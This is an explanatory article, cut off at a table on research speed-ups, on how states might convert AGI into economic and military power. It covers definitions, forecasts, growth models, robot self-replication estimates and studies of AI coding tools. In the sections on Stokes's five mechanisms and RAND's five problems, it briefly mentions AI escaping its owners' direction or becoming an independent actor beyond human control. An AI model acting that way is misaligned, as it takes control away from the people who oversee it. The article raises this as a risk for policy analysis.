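# How states could gain economic and military advantage from deploying artificial general intelligence

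## From capable AI to national power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that could match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. States care about it because intellectual work goes into almost everything that makes a country rich or strong, from running a steel firm to reading satellite photographs. A government that could buy such work as computing time might outproduce or outfight its rivals, though neither is certain. Much of the research comes from American institutes, including the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and focuses mostly on the United States and China. Researchers generally assume, for the sake of analysis, that AGI exists and ask what would happen next, but evidence from today's systems cannot settle what AGI would do.

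### What counts as AGI

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, define it more measurably, as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Both definitions largely exclude jobs such as welding, nursing and lorry driving. A wider definition covers all economically valuable work, including physical work, so meeting it would also require capable robots. The choice of definition matters for national power because a country could have AGI in the cognitive sense and still be short of welders for its shipyards.

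Other definitions are based on economic results. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, lists two: $100 billion in profits, and world economic growth of 10 per cent a year, which is associated with Satya Nadella of Microsoft. These definitions are poorly suited to studying whether AGI would make a country rich, because they count a system as AGI only once it has produced wealth. A system that could do every office job in France, but that no French office had yet adopted, would fail both tests.

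Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) include performance at or above human level on tasks that matter, across a general range and with some autonomy, according to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). These criteria do not mark a sharp line. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, calls the threshold unknown and potentially unknowable. Participants in a meeting that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on expected the dangers to grow with reasoning ability and autonomy, regardless of when any milestone is reached. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind reserves the term "superintelligence" for a further step, AI that consistently outperforms large teams of specialists at tasks that take people years, according to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of his essay.

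By late 2026 the best systems do a good deal of professional work, but unevenly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By the company's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. OpenAI also rates it "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying that no model it had previously released to outsiders reached that level. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts it for 2027 without defining it, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score such a prediction. A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute requires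 AI to beat a top-tenth professional at non-physical work for at most five times the human cost; its median date, assuming AGI comes before 2100, is 2050. Negele and colleagues think 2030 to 2040 plausible, or earlier. Differing definitions explain only some of the spread, and the recent record favours those who forecast faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated progress and company leaders had slightly overestimated it, though 18 months is a short record for judging a date in 2050.

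### Having it, deploying it, gaining by it

Arguments about AGI and power often fail to distinguish four claims: that a country has AGI, that it has deployed it, that it has benefited from it, and that it has gained relative to a rival. Deployment here means using AI at scale in an economy or a military, so a laboratory with a finished, capable model on its servers has not yet deployed it.

Mitre, drawing on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's study of military innovations, argues that the ability to adopt a technology has historically mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. Experts consulted for *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) expected the United States to keep producing the breakthroughs in AI, while China might do better at fitting them into its workflows and weapons. This is consistent with Beijing's stated interests. Chan, in *Competing AI strategies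 for the US and China* (2026), told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming at AGI. All this concerns AI that people have to install, learn and supervise. The historical pattern is a reason for caution, but it may not hold for AGI, which might do part of the installing itself.

AI can raise a country's output without improving its position relative to rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that country A produces 100 units a year and country B produces 80. If AI raises output by half in both, they produce 150 and 120, and A's economy is still 1.25 times the size of B's. If only A deploys AI, the ratio rises to almost 1.9. But if A has the better system and uses it badly, gaining 20 per cent while B gains 50, both produce 120 and A loses its entire lead. A country could therefore suffer relative economic and military decline,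 which *AI National Security Scenarios* lists among the risks of slow adoption, even as its citizens grow better off.

Military strength is mostly relative, so a state's military gain from AGI depends on what its rivals already have, whereas for living standards the absolute gain matters most. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to widen the gap between armies that have absorbed modern AI and those that have not. He expects a smaller gain against an advanced military that lacks only AGI, because ordinary AI would already supply many of the benefits of speed.

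### Down the chain with one drone

Conversion is the series of steps that turn AI capability into economic output, weapons or political influence. For example, a state with an AI engineer as good as its best human engineers might ask it for a better attack drone.

The AI has to be able to do the job, and present systems give only a faint idea of this step. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra simulated a car's suspension on a mountain road and then produced full drawings and a parts list for a radio-controlled car. This is evidence only about today's AI, and a toy car is far simpler than a weapon that must fly through jamming, but the example does show that an AI engineer's product is a set of drawings.

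The state also needs enough computing power to run many copies of the AI engineer at once. Mitre asks senators to imagine having the equivalent of a million programmers on demand, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. Each copy occupies chips for as long as it works, so the size of this workforce depends on inference compute, the computing power used to run AI after training. If a country's data centres can run 200,000 copies at once and the air force uses 50,000 for drones, 150,000 are left for code-breaking, medicine and everything else.

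Genewein expects this limit to loosen very fast. He estimates that over the past decade, computing power per dollar rose about 1.5-fold a year and the efficiency of training algorithms rose three- to sixfold a year. At the low end, these gains combine to 4.5-fold a year, or more than three million-fold in ten years. That is in line with his projection that a task needing $1 billion of computing today could need $1,000 in a decade. His cautious estimate has the number of available agents rising more than a thousandfold by 2030. The algorithmic figure is the weak point because it covers only the cost of training, and a model that is cheap to train may still be expensive to run.

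To adopt an AGI as an engineer, a defence ministry has to give it access to secret test records, let it change specifications, and accept designs that no person drew. If every drawing needs three signatures, approvals will delay the work however fast the AGI produces designs. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* also argues that AGI could produce strategic surprise only if its uses are transparent and militaries build them into their capabilities.

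A new drone design must still be tested and manufactured. Suppose design used to take six months, flight testing four and setting up a production line eight. If AI cuts design to a week, the programme shrinks from eighteen months to a little over twelve, a saving of only about a third. Production limits can outweigh even this gain. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 of the old drones a month and a fifth of them hit their targets, for 2,000 hits. The new model hits three times in ten, but it needs a scarce motor, so the factory can make only 6,000 a month. Monthly hits fall to 1,800, even though each drone is more likely to hit.

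An advocate of AGI could fairly reply to these calculations that AI would also shorten the steps after the initial design. It could simulate most of the test flights, redesign the drone around a motor that suppliers have in stock, and reschedule the production line. But an aircraft still has to fly in real wind before anyone trusts it, and somebody has to build the machine tools. Much of the disagreement about AGI and national power is about how much of the work AI can't speed up.

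In war, enemies adapt to new weapons. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where each advance in drones has led to more jamming and netting, and he expects any system that gives one side a marked advantage to become a preferred target for the other. An army that had integrated AGI would then have to keep replacing the systems it lost, and the rate of resupply would limit how much it gained from AGI.

The last step is turning military strength into a political result, and engineering helps least here. Weisiger notes that a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan. An occupied population might resist harder if it attributed every friendly message to the occupier's AI. Turning military strength into political results is even harder between nuclear powers. James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, argues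 that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

The chain can also form a feedback loop, in which extra output pays for more chips and those chips produce more output. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that grows this way until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

### Five mechanisms

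Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, August 2026) applies the idea of conversion to the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, and he calls his method informed speculation. He mainly argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The AGI would have to be capable of specific, valuable tasks and do them cost-effectively compared with the other options. In the drone case, the AI's design would compete with a cheap human design that already works well enough. Stokes thinks conversion could sometimes prove unworkable.

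He names five mechanisms through which AGI could move the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI acts against its owners' intentions or escapes their direction
- downstream political effects

The effects on this list can also harm a state. Loss of control would hurt whoever deployed the system, and perhaps everyone else. Political effects may begin at home, which is why Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's impact on American society as well as ways to keep technology from China. He also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a state that has fallen behind can catch up by copying.

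In his account, the choices facing the two governments change across four phases: both pursue AGI, one is close to achieving it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. He adds that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. A government could then be in the third phase while believing it is in the first.

### Domination, or five problems

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. A country could double its output and win every regional war it fought without coming close to such a lead.

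*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, comes close to saying that the leader would clear that threshold. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, with hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's forces. He also thinks economic growth of tens of per cent a year is plausible. At 30 per cent a year, an economy grows almost fourteenfold in ten years, compared with about a third at 3 per cent. His conclusion follows if one grants some large premises. He is writing about superintelligence, which is more than AGI, and the industrial explosion he describes also depends on solving robotics. AGI without robots would speed up design, but people would still do the physical work in factories.

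RAND's agenda is broader and less dramatic. Mitre's testimony, based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, sets out five hard problems. AGI might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to respond in kind. It might cause a systemic shift in military competition, changing the balance between hiding and finding, precision and mass, and central and local command as several armed forces adopt it at scale. It might guide people without expertise through making dangerous weapons. It might become an independent actor beyond human control. Finally, the pursuit of AGI might cause a war, regardless of how useful the technology proved to be.

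Two of the five problems, wonder weapons and systemic shifts, bear directly on what a state could gain. They call for different policies, since a state benefits from a wonder weapon by getting it first and from a systemic shift by adapting best. Mitre warns in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that progress on one of the five problems may undermine progress on another. Racing to build a wonder weapon, for example, can frighten a rival into acting early. Karl Mueller explains in Kreps and colleagues' volume that this fear need not be well founded, because leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. A government that feared a disarming first strike might attack to prevent it, even if such a strike were technically impossible.

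## Automated labour: how much more could a country produce?

A country can buy machine tools or build a port within a few years, but it can't quickly enlarge its workforce, because a new worker takes about two decades to raise and train. AGI could loosen that limit. A country with enough chips could add office labour by running more copies of a program, and if robots were good enough, it could add factory labour by building more of them. Economists' and AI researchers' estimates of the effect on output range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year to an industrial economy that doubles every year. The estimates differ mainly because of different assumptions about how much of the work machines can do and how much the remaining work would limit output.

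### A production function with AI workers in it

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND study that introduced the term, writes a country's output as

Y = K^α × (X × L)^(1−α), with L = H + η × A

Y is what the country produces in a year. K is its physical capital, such as factories, lorries and machine tools, excluding AI hardware. X is how sophisticated its production methods are overall. L is effective labour, counted in human-worker equivalents. H is the number of human workers, A is the number of AI workers, and η (eta) is how much work one AI worker does relative to one human. The exponent α (alpha) is capital's share of output, set at 0.3 in the examples here.

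If a country with 100 million workers gained the million top programmers Mitre asked senators to imagine, and each did the work of ten ordinary employees (η = 10), its effective labour would rise from 100 million to 110 million. With capital fixed, output would rise by a factor of 1.1^0.7, or about 7 per cent, which a rich country growing at 2 per cent a year would gain in about three and a half years without them. Ten million such agents would double effective labour and multiply output by 1.62 (2^0.7). A tenfold rise in effective labour would multiply output by about 5.

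Output grows less than labour in these calculations because the new workers have to share the existing equipment. Because equipment is scarcer relative to labour, doubling effective labour while capital stays fixed raises the return on capital by 62 per cent, which gives investors a strong reason to build more. Once capital has also doubled, output has exactly doubled, and from then on it grows in proportion to labour and capital together.

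How long capital takes to catch up depends on how much the country invests. Sytsma models two extremes: capital either adjusts almost at once or builds up slowly out of savings. Figures from the model of US growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) can illustrate the slow case. Capital is worth two and a half years of output, a fifth of output is invested, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, so capital grows by 3 per cent a year. If effective labour suddenly doubled, capital growth would jump to 8 per cent and then slow, and it would take more than a decade to make up even half of the capital shortfall. A government able to push investment well above a fifth of output would get the full benefit of its AI workers much sooner.

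### Workers that a country can build

Ordinary economies can't grow fast for long just by investing more. If a country doubles its capital while its workforce stays the same, output rises by only 23 per cent (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), but the cost of replacing worn-out machinery doubles. If it keeps adding capital, eventually all its investment goes into replacing old equipment.

A country that could build its workers would escape this limit, because its investment would buy both machines and the labour to run them. Suppose $100 of machinery and robots produces $50 of goods a year, and $10 of that stock wears out each year. If the owners reinvest all $50, the stock grows by 40 per cent in the first year, and by 40 per cent again in the second, since no input has become scarcer. But growth this fast requires people to forgo consumption. If the owners reinvest half of the output, the stock grows by 15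 per cent a year, and if they reinvest a fifth, as in the US figures above, it doesn't grow at all.

Growth of this kind is fast but steady. Superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises, requires machines that get better or cheaper as the economy expands, usually through research. According to an essay from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, the human economy has historically grown superexponentially, doubling faster on average the bigger it got. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas early doublings surely took millennia.

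Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that an AI workforce could restore increasing returns to scale, in which doubling every input more than doubles output. They add that this workforce could expand very quickly, and that automating many jobs in a short period would bring a burst of extra output. Together these effects could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times faster, a speed-up comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out such growth. They also caution against high confidence in it, partly because land, energy and capital may be hard to accumulate quickly.

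### When only office work is cheap

Sytsma's formula adds AI labour to human labour. This assumes that an AI worker could do any job and that the ten-millionth would be as useful as the first. He defends this by citing the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can, including physical work such as bricklaying. Purely cognitive AGI would not meet that definition, because it would supply unlimited architects but no more bricklayers.

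To model that, divide all work into cognitive work (C) and physical work (P), give them equal weight, and set both at 1 to begin with. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, output is

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

which also starts at 1. Ten times as much cognitive work raises output to 1.82. A hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and an infinite amount only to 2. Extra designs are worth little once every bricklayer is busy.

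Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links" and derive the ceiling for any share of the economy. If AI does without limit the tasks that account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), provided nothing else changes. The factors for four values of s are:

| Work that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
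| Cognitive labour, a third of GDP | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of GDP | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The one-third figure comes from Jones and Tonetti, who assume that half of labour's roughly two-thirds share of US GDP pays for cognitive work. They prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited free cognitive work would add less than a fifth to GDP. The result depends heavily on σ. At 0.75 the same automation would more than triple output, and at 1 or above output would have no ceiling. They cite Alwyn Young's estimate that σ between capital and labour is 0.4 to 0.5, but it comes from economies in which the supply of either input changed gradually, and nobody has measured what happens when one input becomes a million times more plentiful.

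The ceiling also assumes that displaced office workers don't take other jobs. If they all took up physical work and had the tools for it, P would double and output in the half-and-half economy would reach 4. In practice, a tax lawyer can't quickly become an electrician, so output would rise slowly and stay below 4.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to speed up the retraining of desk workers for manual jobs by directing them as they work. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that the switch from desk jobs would double the number of manual workers. Multiplied together and rounded down, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold without any new robots.

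Davidson and Hadshar's evidence is that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. But a top firm may owe its position as much to good equipment or a good location as to good management, and a country can't get equipment or a location from advice. Davidson and Hadshar, who call their paper a rough research note, make some allowance for equipment. The tenfold rise would also happen only once.

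The bottleneck also affects how the outputs of two rival countries compare. Suppose country B has 1.5 times the physical capacity of country A (P = 1.5 against 1) and equal cognitive capacity. Without AGI, A produces 1 and B produces 1.2. If only A gets AGI, its output rises to 2 and it overtakes B by a wide margin. If B then gets AGI too, its output rises to 3. With unlimited cognitive work on both sides, relative output depends entirely on physical capacity, so the country with more factories and more people able to work in them regains the lead.

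Dependence on weak links may also create a military vulnerability. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a malicious user of AI could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, and that damage to one link can do great harm when a whole chain depends on it. By the same logic, a wartime enemy could badly harm a largely automated country by disrupting the few jobs that still needed people.

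### What coding tools have done inside firms

Software development is currently the best place to look for weak links, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. The results concern today's AI tools, which people direct and check, but they show what happens when one stage of a job suddenly takes much less work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured progress by merged pull requests. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review, and merging adds it to the product. Its records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The study compared each developer's output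 before and after first using AI, and accounted for trends affecting everyone by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

The announcement itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer began using AI, then kept rising as the developer gained experience. Under the strictest controls for calendar month, average output reached 1.5 times its earlier level. The company approached its target of doubling output only in the tenth month. Longer working hours accounted for at most a fifth of the increase, and the extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gains were concentrated in newer parts of the codebase and barely appeared in the oldest, so a defence ministry with decades-old software might gain less.

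Each code reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more code than human review did. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, though some flaws may not have surfaced yet. Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues don't claim to know the exact size of its effect. They consider the company an unusually favourable case because it set no limits on AI spending. Earlier studies they review found speed-ups of 21 to 56 per cent on isolated tasks, but a 19 per cent slowdown among experienced open-source developers.

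Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how AI tools affected both the amount of code developers wrote and the number of finished products they released. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, they matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50 per cent more projects, but the number of finished releases rose by only 30 per cent.

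Demirer and colleagues use this decline to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. If that figure held for a whole economy split equally between cognitive and physical work, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by just 26 per cent. But they estimated it within software production, and they warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields. Their sample also leaves out most of the software that companies write for internal use.

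Users were a further bottleneck. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of them. Either the additional apps weren't very good or people took time to find them, and the data can't show which. This is a reason for a state interested in power to be wary of counting what AI produces, since a ministry could receive ten times as many reports without having any more time to read them.

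*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a similar gap at national scale, using a classifier to detect AI-written code in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29 per cent of the functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but this raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

These findings are all consistent with optimism about AGI. Reviewing code and preparing a release are intellectual tasks, so AGI would by definition be able to do most of them, and the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues measured might disappear. The firm in He and colleagues' study had already begun to automate code review. The studies provide much less evidence about physical work, where the obstacle is a shortage of physical labour that better software alone won't fix.

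### Robots that build robots

Robots could let a country manufacture physical labour too. Davidson and Hadshar describe a network of factories in which AI-controlled machines make parts for other machines. The network as a whole can reproduce itself, so individual robots don't need to copy themselves. The important number is how long the network takes to double.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly manufacturers could double their physical capital. The first estimate is based on US manufacturers, which in 2022 produced goods worth about half the value of their physical capital. If they had made nothing but more capital, they could have doubled it in roughly two years. Running factories day and night under better management would shorten this to about a year or less.

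Their other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A US manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock at the pace of the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in five months. But that price assumes the manufacturer can use existing factories. Doubling the robot population would also require new factories, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. These costs raise the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human managers and engineers lower it to about one year.

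Even so, their appendix estimates that the first real-world doublings would take "a few years", and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The doubling time would matter a great deal to a government planning for war. Over six years, a robot force that doubled every year would grow 64-fold, while one that doubled every three years would grow fourfold.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses much better data. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, combines US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others with data on the equipment each industry holds. He then replaces human workers with robots and chips and calculates which mix of industries would grow fastest if the economy reinvested all its output. He estimates that physical output would double about once a year with 2017 production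 methods and no new inventions, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it.

He argues that today's economy grows more slowly because Americans consume about four-fifths of their output and most of the investment replaces worn-out capital, since extra factories would have no one to staff them. Robot costs hardly change his result. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, from the technical series behind the article, he finds that the economy would still double in just over two years if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, even if factories kept their present hours.

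A real country would start far from that ideal mix. It would have plenty of restaurants and clothes shops, but few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to make them quickly. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation first doubles in about four years, then doubles again in about two, and robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, doubling in closer to two years than one.

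One commenter on Binder's technical post thought that chip factories might limit growth, because the industry is complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips make up a small fraction of the capital required and that a planner could offset long lead times by expanding chip production early. His calculation includes the chips that every industry needs, but it assumes that more equipment is enough to expand chip-making. If only a few firms know how to make the chips, a shortage could still hold back much larger industries.

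Another reader asked who would buy all the goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. A third answered that rival powers could absorb any amount of output in an arms race. That reply is bleak but relevant to national power, because military demand has no obvious limit.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. They guess, from cost trends in other industries, that the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every third one, the first three doublings would take three years and the next three only eighteen months. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, and support this by noting that fruit flies reproduce that fast. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can replicate quickly, but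 they are weak evidence that industrial equipment such as steel mills could do the same.

### Where the growth estimates diverge

Jones and Tonetti report two low estimates for the coming decade. Daron Acemoglu (2024) expects AI to raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) question some of his data choices and estimate 0.7 points. Binder objects that a widely cited forecast of this kind essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 capabilities for ten years. If so, the forecast applies to existing tools and is of little use for predicting the effects of AGI.

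Jones and Tonetti allow AI to keep improving in their simulations, where automation produces new ideas that lead to more automation. When they assume that AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years in US business, growth rises only to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. When they assume that the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Output then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The equations no longer describe a real economy at that point, but the result shows that weak links delay explosive growth in their model without ruling it out.

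Both simulations rest on shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call heroic. From its answers they calculate that in US business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The fast scenario also starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about double the US trend of 2 per cent.

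The paper is a draft, and its critics have responded to different versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an early version in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. He attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. By July, the paper's fastest scenario had growth reaching 13 per cent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones will consider.

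Jones and Tonetti list several works on the other side that derive explosive growth from automating both production and research, including Davidson (2021), Erdil and Besiroglu, and Korinek and Suh (2024). But Demirer and colleagues describe Korinek and Suh's paper as a race between automation and the build-up of capital, in which inputs with a fixed supply could still hold growth back. *GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, lets users test different assumptions. It combines a model of how computing power improves AI, a model of which jobs AI can take over, and a growth model in which rapid investment carries extra costs. Epoch AI offers it as a tool for exploring scenarios, so the credibility of a high growth figure depends on the assumptions the user chooses.

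Coey may overstate how much weak links limit growth. In Binder's tables, every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so a steel mill can't replace missing ore with extra electricity. That makes inputs even harder to substitute than Jones and Tonetti assume, yet Binder gets far faster growth because machines in his economy can make every input, including the machines that do the work. Growth also becomes explosive in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do every task. The two sides therefore agree about a fully automated economy, but disagree about whether and when one will exist.

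They also disagree about how much growth would slow if people still had to do a few tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if people must always do 5 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which they put at half a per cent a year. Binder replies that everyone whose job had disappeared could take up the remaining work. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could rise twentyfold before labour ran short, and he expects engineers to automate the last tasks by then. For a state competing with rivals over ten or twenty years, a twentyfold rise would matter far more than slow growth afterwards. But it requires robots that can do the other 95 per cent of tasks, including most construction and repair work, and Binder assumes such robots without showing when they will be available. The person who posted Moorhouse's interview with Binder,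 *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), to a discussion forum similarly complained that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

The two camps also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast GDP, which counts services such as haircuts and nursing at their market prices, so expensive human services weigh heavily in it. Binder counts physical output because, he argues, prices would become meaningless once machines made nearly everything. A country's GDP could grow modestly while its production of steel and drones doubled every couple of years, and its neighbours would worry more about the steel and drones than about the GDP growth.

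If physical output could grow that way, population would matter much less to national power. Binder expects that a small country with an automated industrial base could field more firepower than a far more populous country without one. Reaching AGI first might also matter less. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the possibility that authoritarian states could reach AGI after their rivals and still achieve industrial dominance first.

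## Automated science: how much faster could research go?

Extra workers and robots let a country make more of what it already knows how to make, but developing a quieter submarine or a better battery takes research. Research is largely intellectual work, which AGI could supply in bulk. The speedup would depend on the field. The same data centre of AI scientists might transform mathematics but bring a new drug to patients only a few years sooner.

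### From researchers to ideas

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the number of people looking for ideas to the number they find. A common version is

dA/dt = δ × S^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is how much it grows in a year. S is research effort, human and AI together, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive research is in general. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is below 1, they make less than twice as many because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) sets how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old ideas help, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

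If λ is 0.5 and AGI multiplies research effort by ten, discoveries at first come about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5). If it multiplies effort by a hundred, they come ten times as fast.

Whether the faster growth lasts depends on φ. Suppose a technology has been improving by 2 per cent a year and φ is 0, so that old ideas neither help nor hinder new discoveries. With ten times the research effort, it improves by 6.3 per cent in the first year. Researchers add the same amount each year to a growing total, so the growth rate falls back to 2 per cent after 34 years. By then the technology is 3.2 times as good as it was at the start, compared with 1.7 times without the extra researchers. If φ is −1, growth is back to 2 per cent after only 17 years. The country keeps what it has discovered, but a one-off rise in effort doesn't permanently speed up its technology's growth unless φ is at least 1.

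The evidence that φ is below 1 comes largely from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Effort kept rising while each researcher achieved less. For example, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from productivity growth, which also depends on other things. They matched census records of US firms to patents and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. A 1 per cent increase in a firm's research spending went with a 0.26 per cent increase in its patents at the start of the period and a 0.48 per cent increase at the end. At the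 later rate, ten times the spending would bring about three times the patents, close to the λ = 0.5 example, though ordinary changes in company budgets are weak evidence about a tenfold jump. The part of growth not explained by firms' own patents had weakened, possibly because firms now gain less from each other's ideas. Patents cover only some ideas, and Fort and colleagues don't claim that research spending caused the increase in patents. But if they are right, AGI could keep producing inventions at a good rate without removing whatever is holding back growth today.

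Even if Bloom and colleagues are right, progress could stay fast for as long as research effort kept multiplying. With λ at 0.5 and φ at 0, a country that doubled its research effort every year would eventually improve its technology by 41 per cent a year. The number of AI scientists might double every year for some years, if the country could keep adding chips.

### Tests that nobody can hurry

The idea production function treats research as one activity, but much research consists of waiting for physical tests. Suppose a new missile engine takes ten years to develop, five for design and analysis and five for firing engines on a test stand. Unlimited thinking would eliminate only the first five years, so the project would take half as long.

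More generally, if tests that can't be sped up take a share f of a project's time, and AI makes everything else k times faster, the project runs 1 ÷ (f + (1−f)/k) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, from computer science. The testing shares below are illustrative assumptions.

| Field | Share of time spent on tests | Speed-up with thinking ten times faster | Speed-up with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
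| Mathematics | 1% | 9.2 | 100 |
| Software | 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| Aircraft | 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| Drugs | 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

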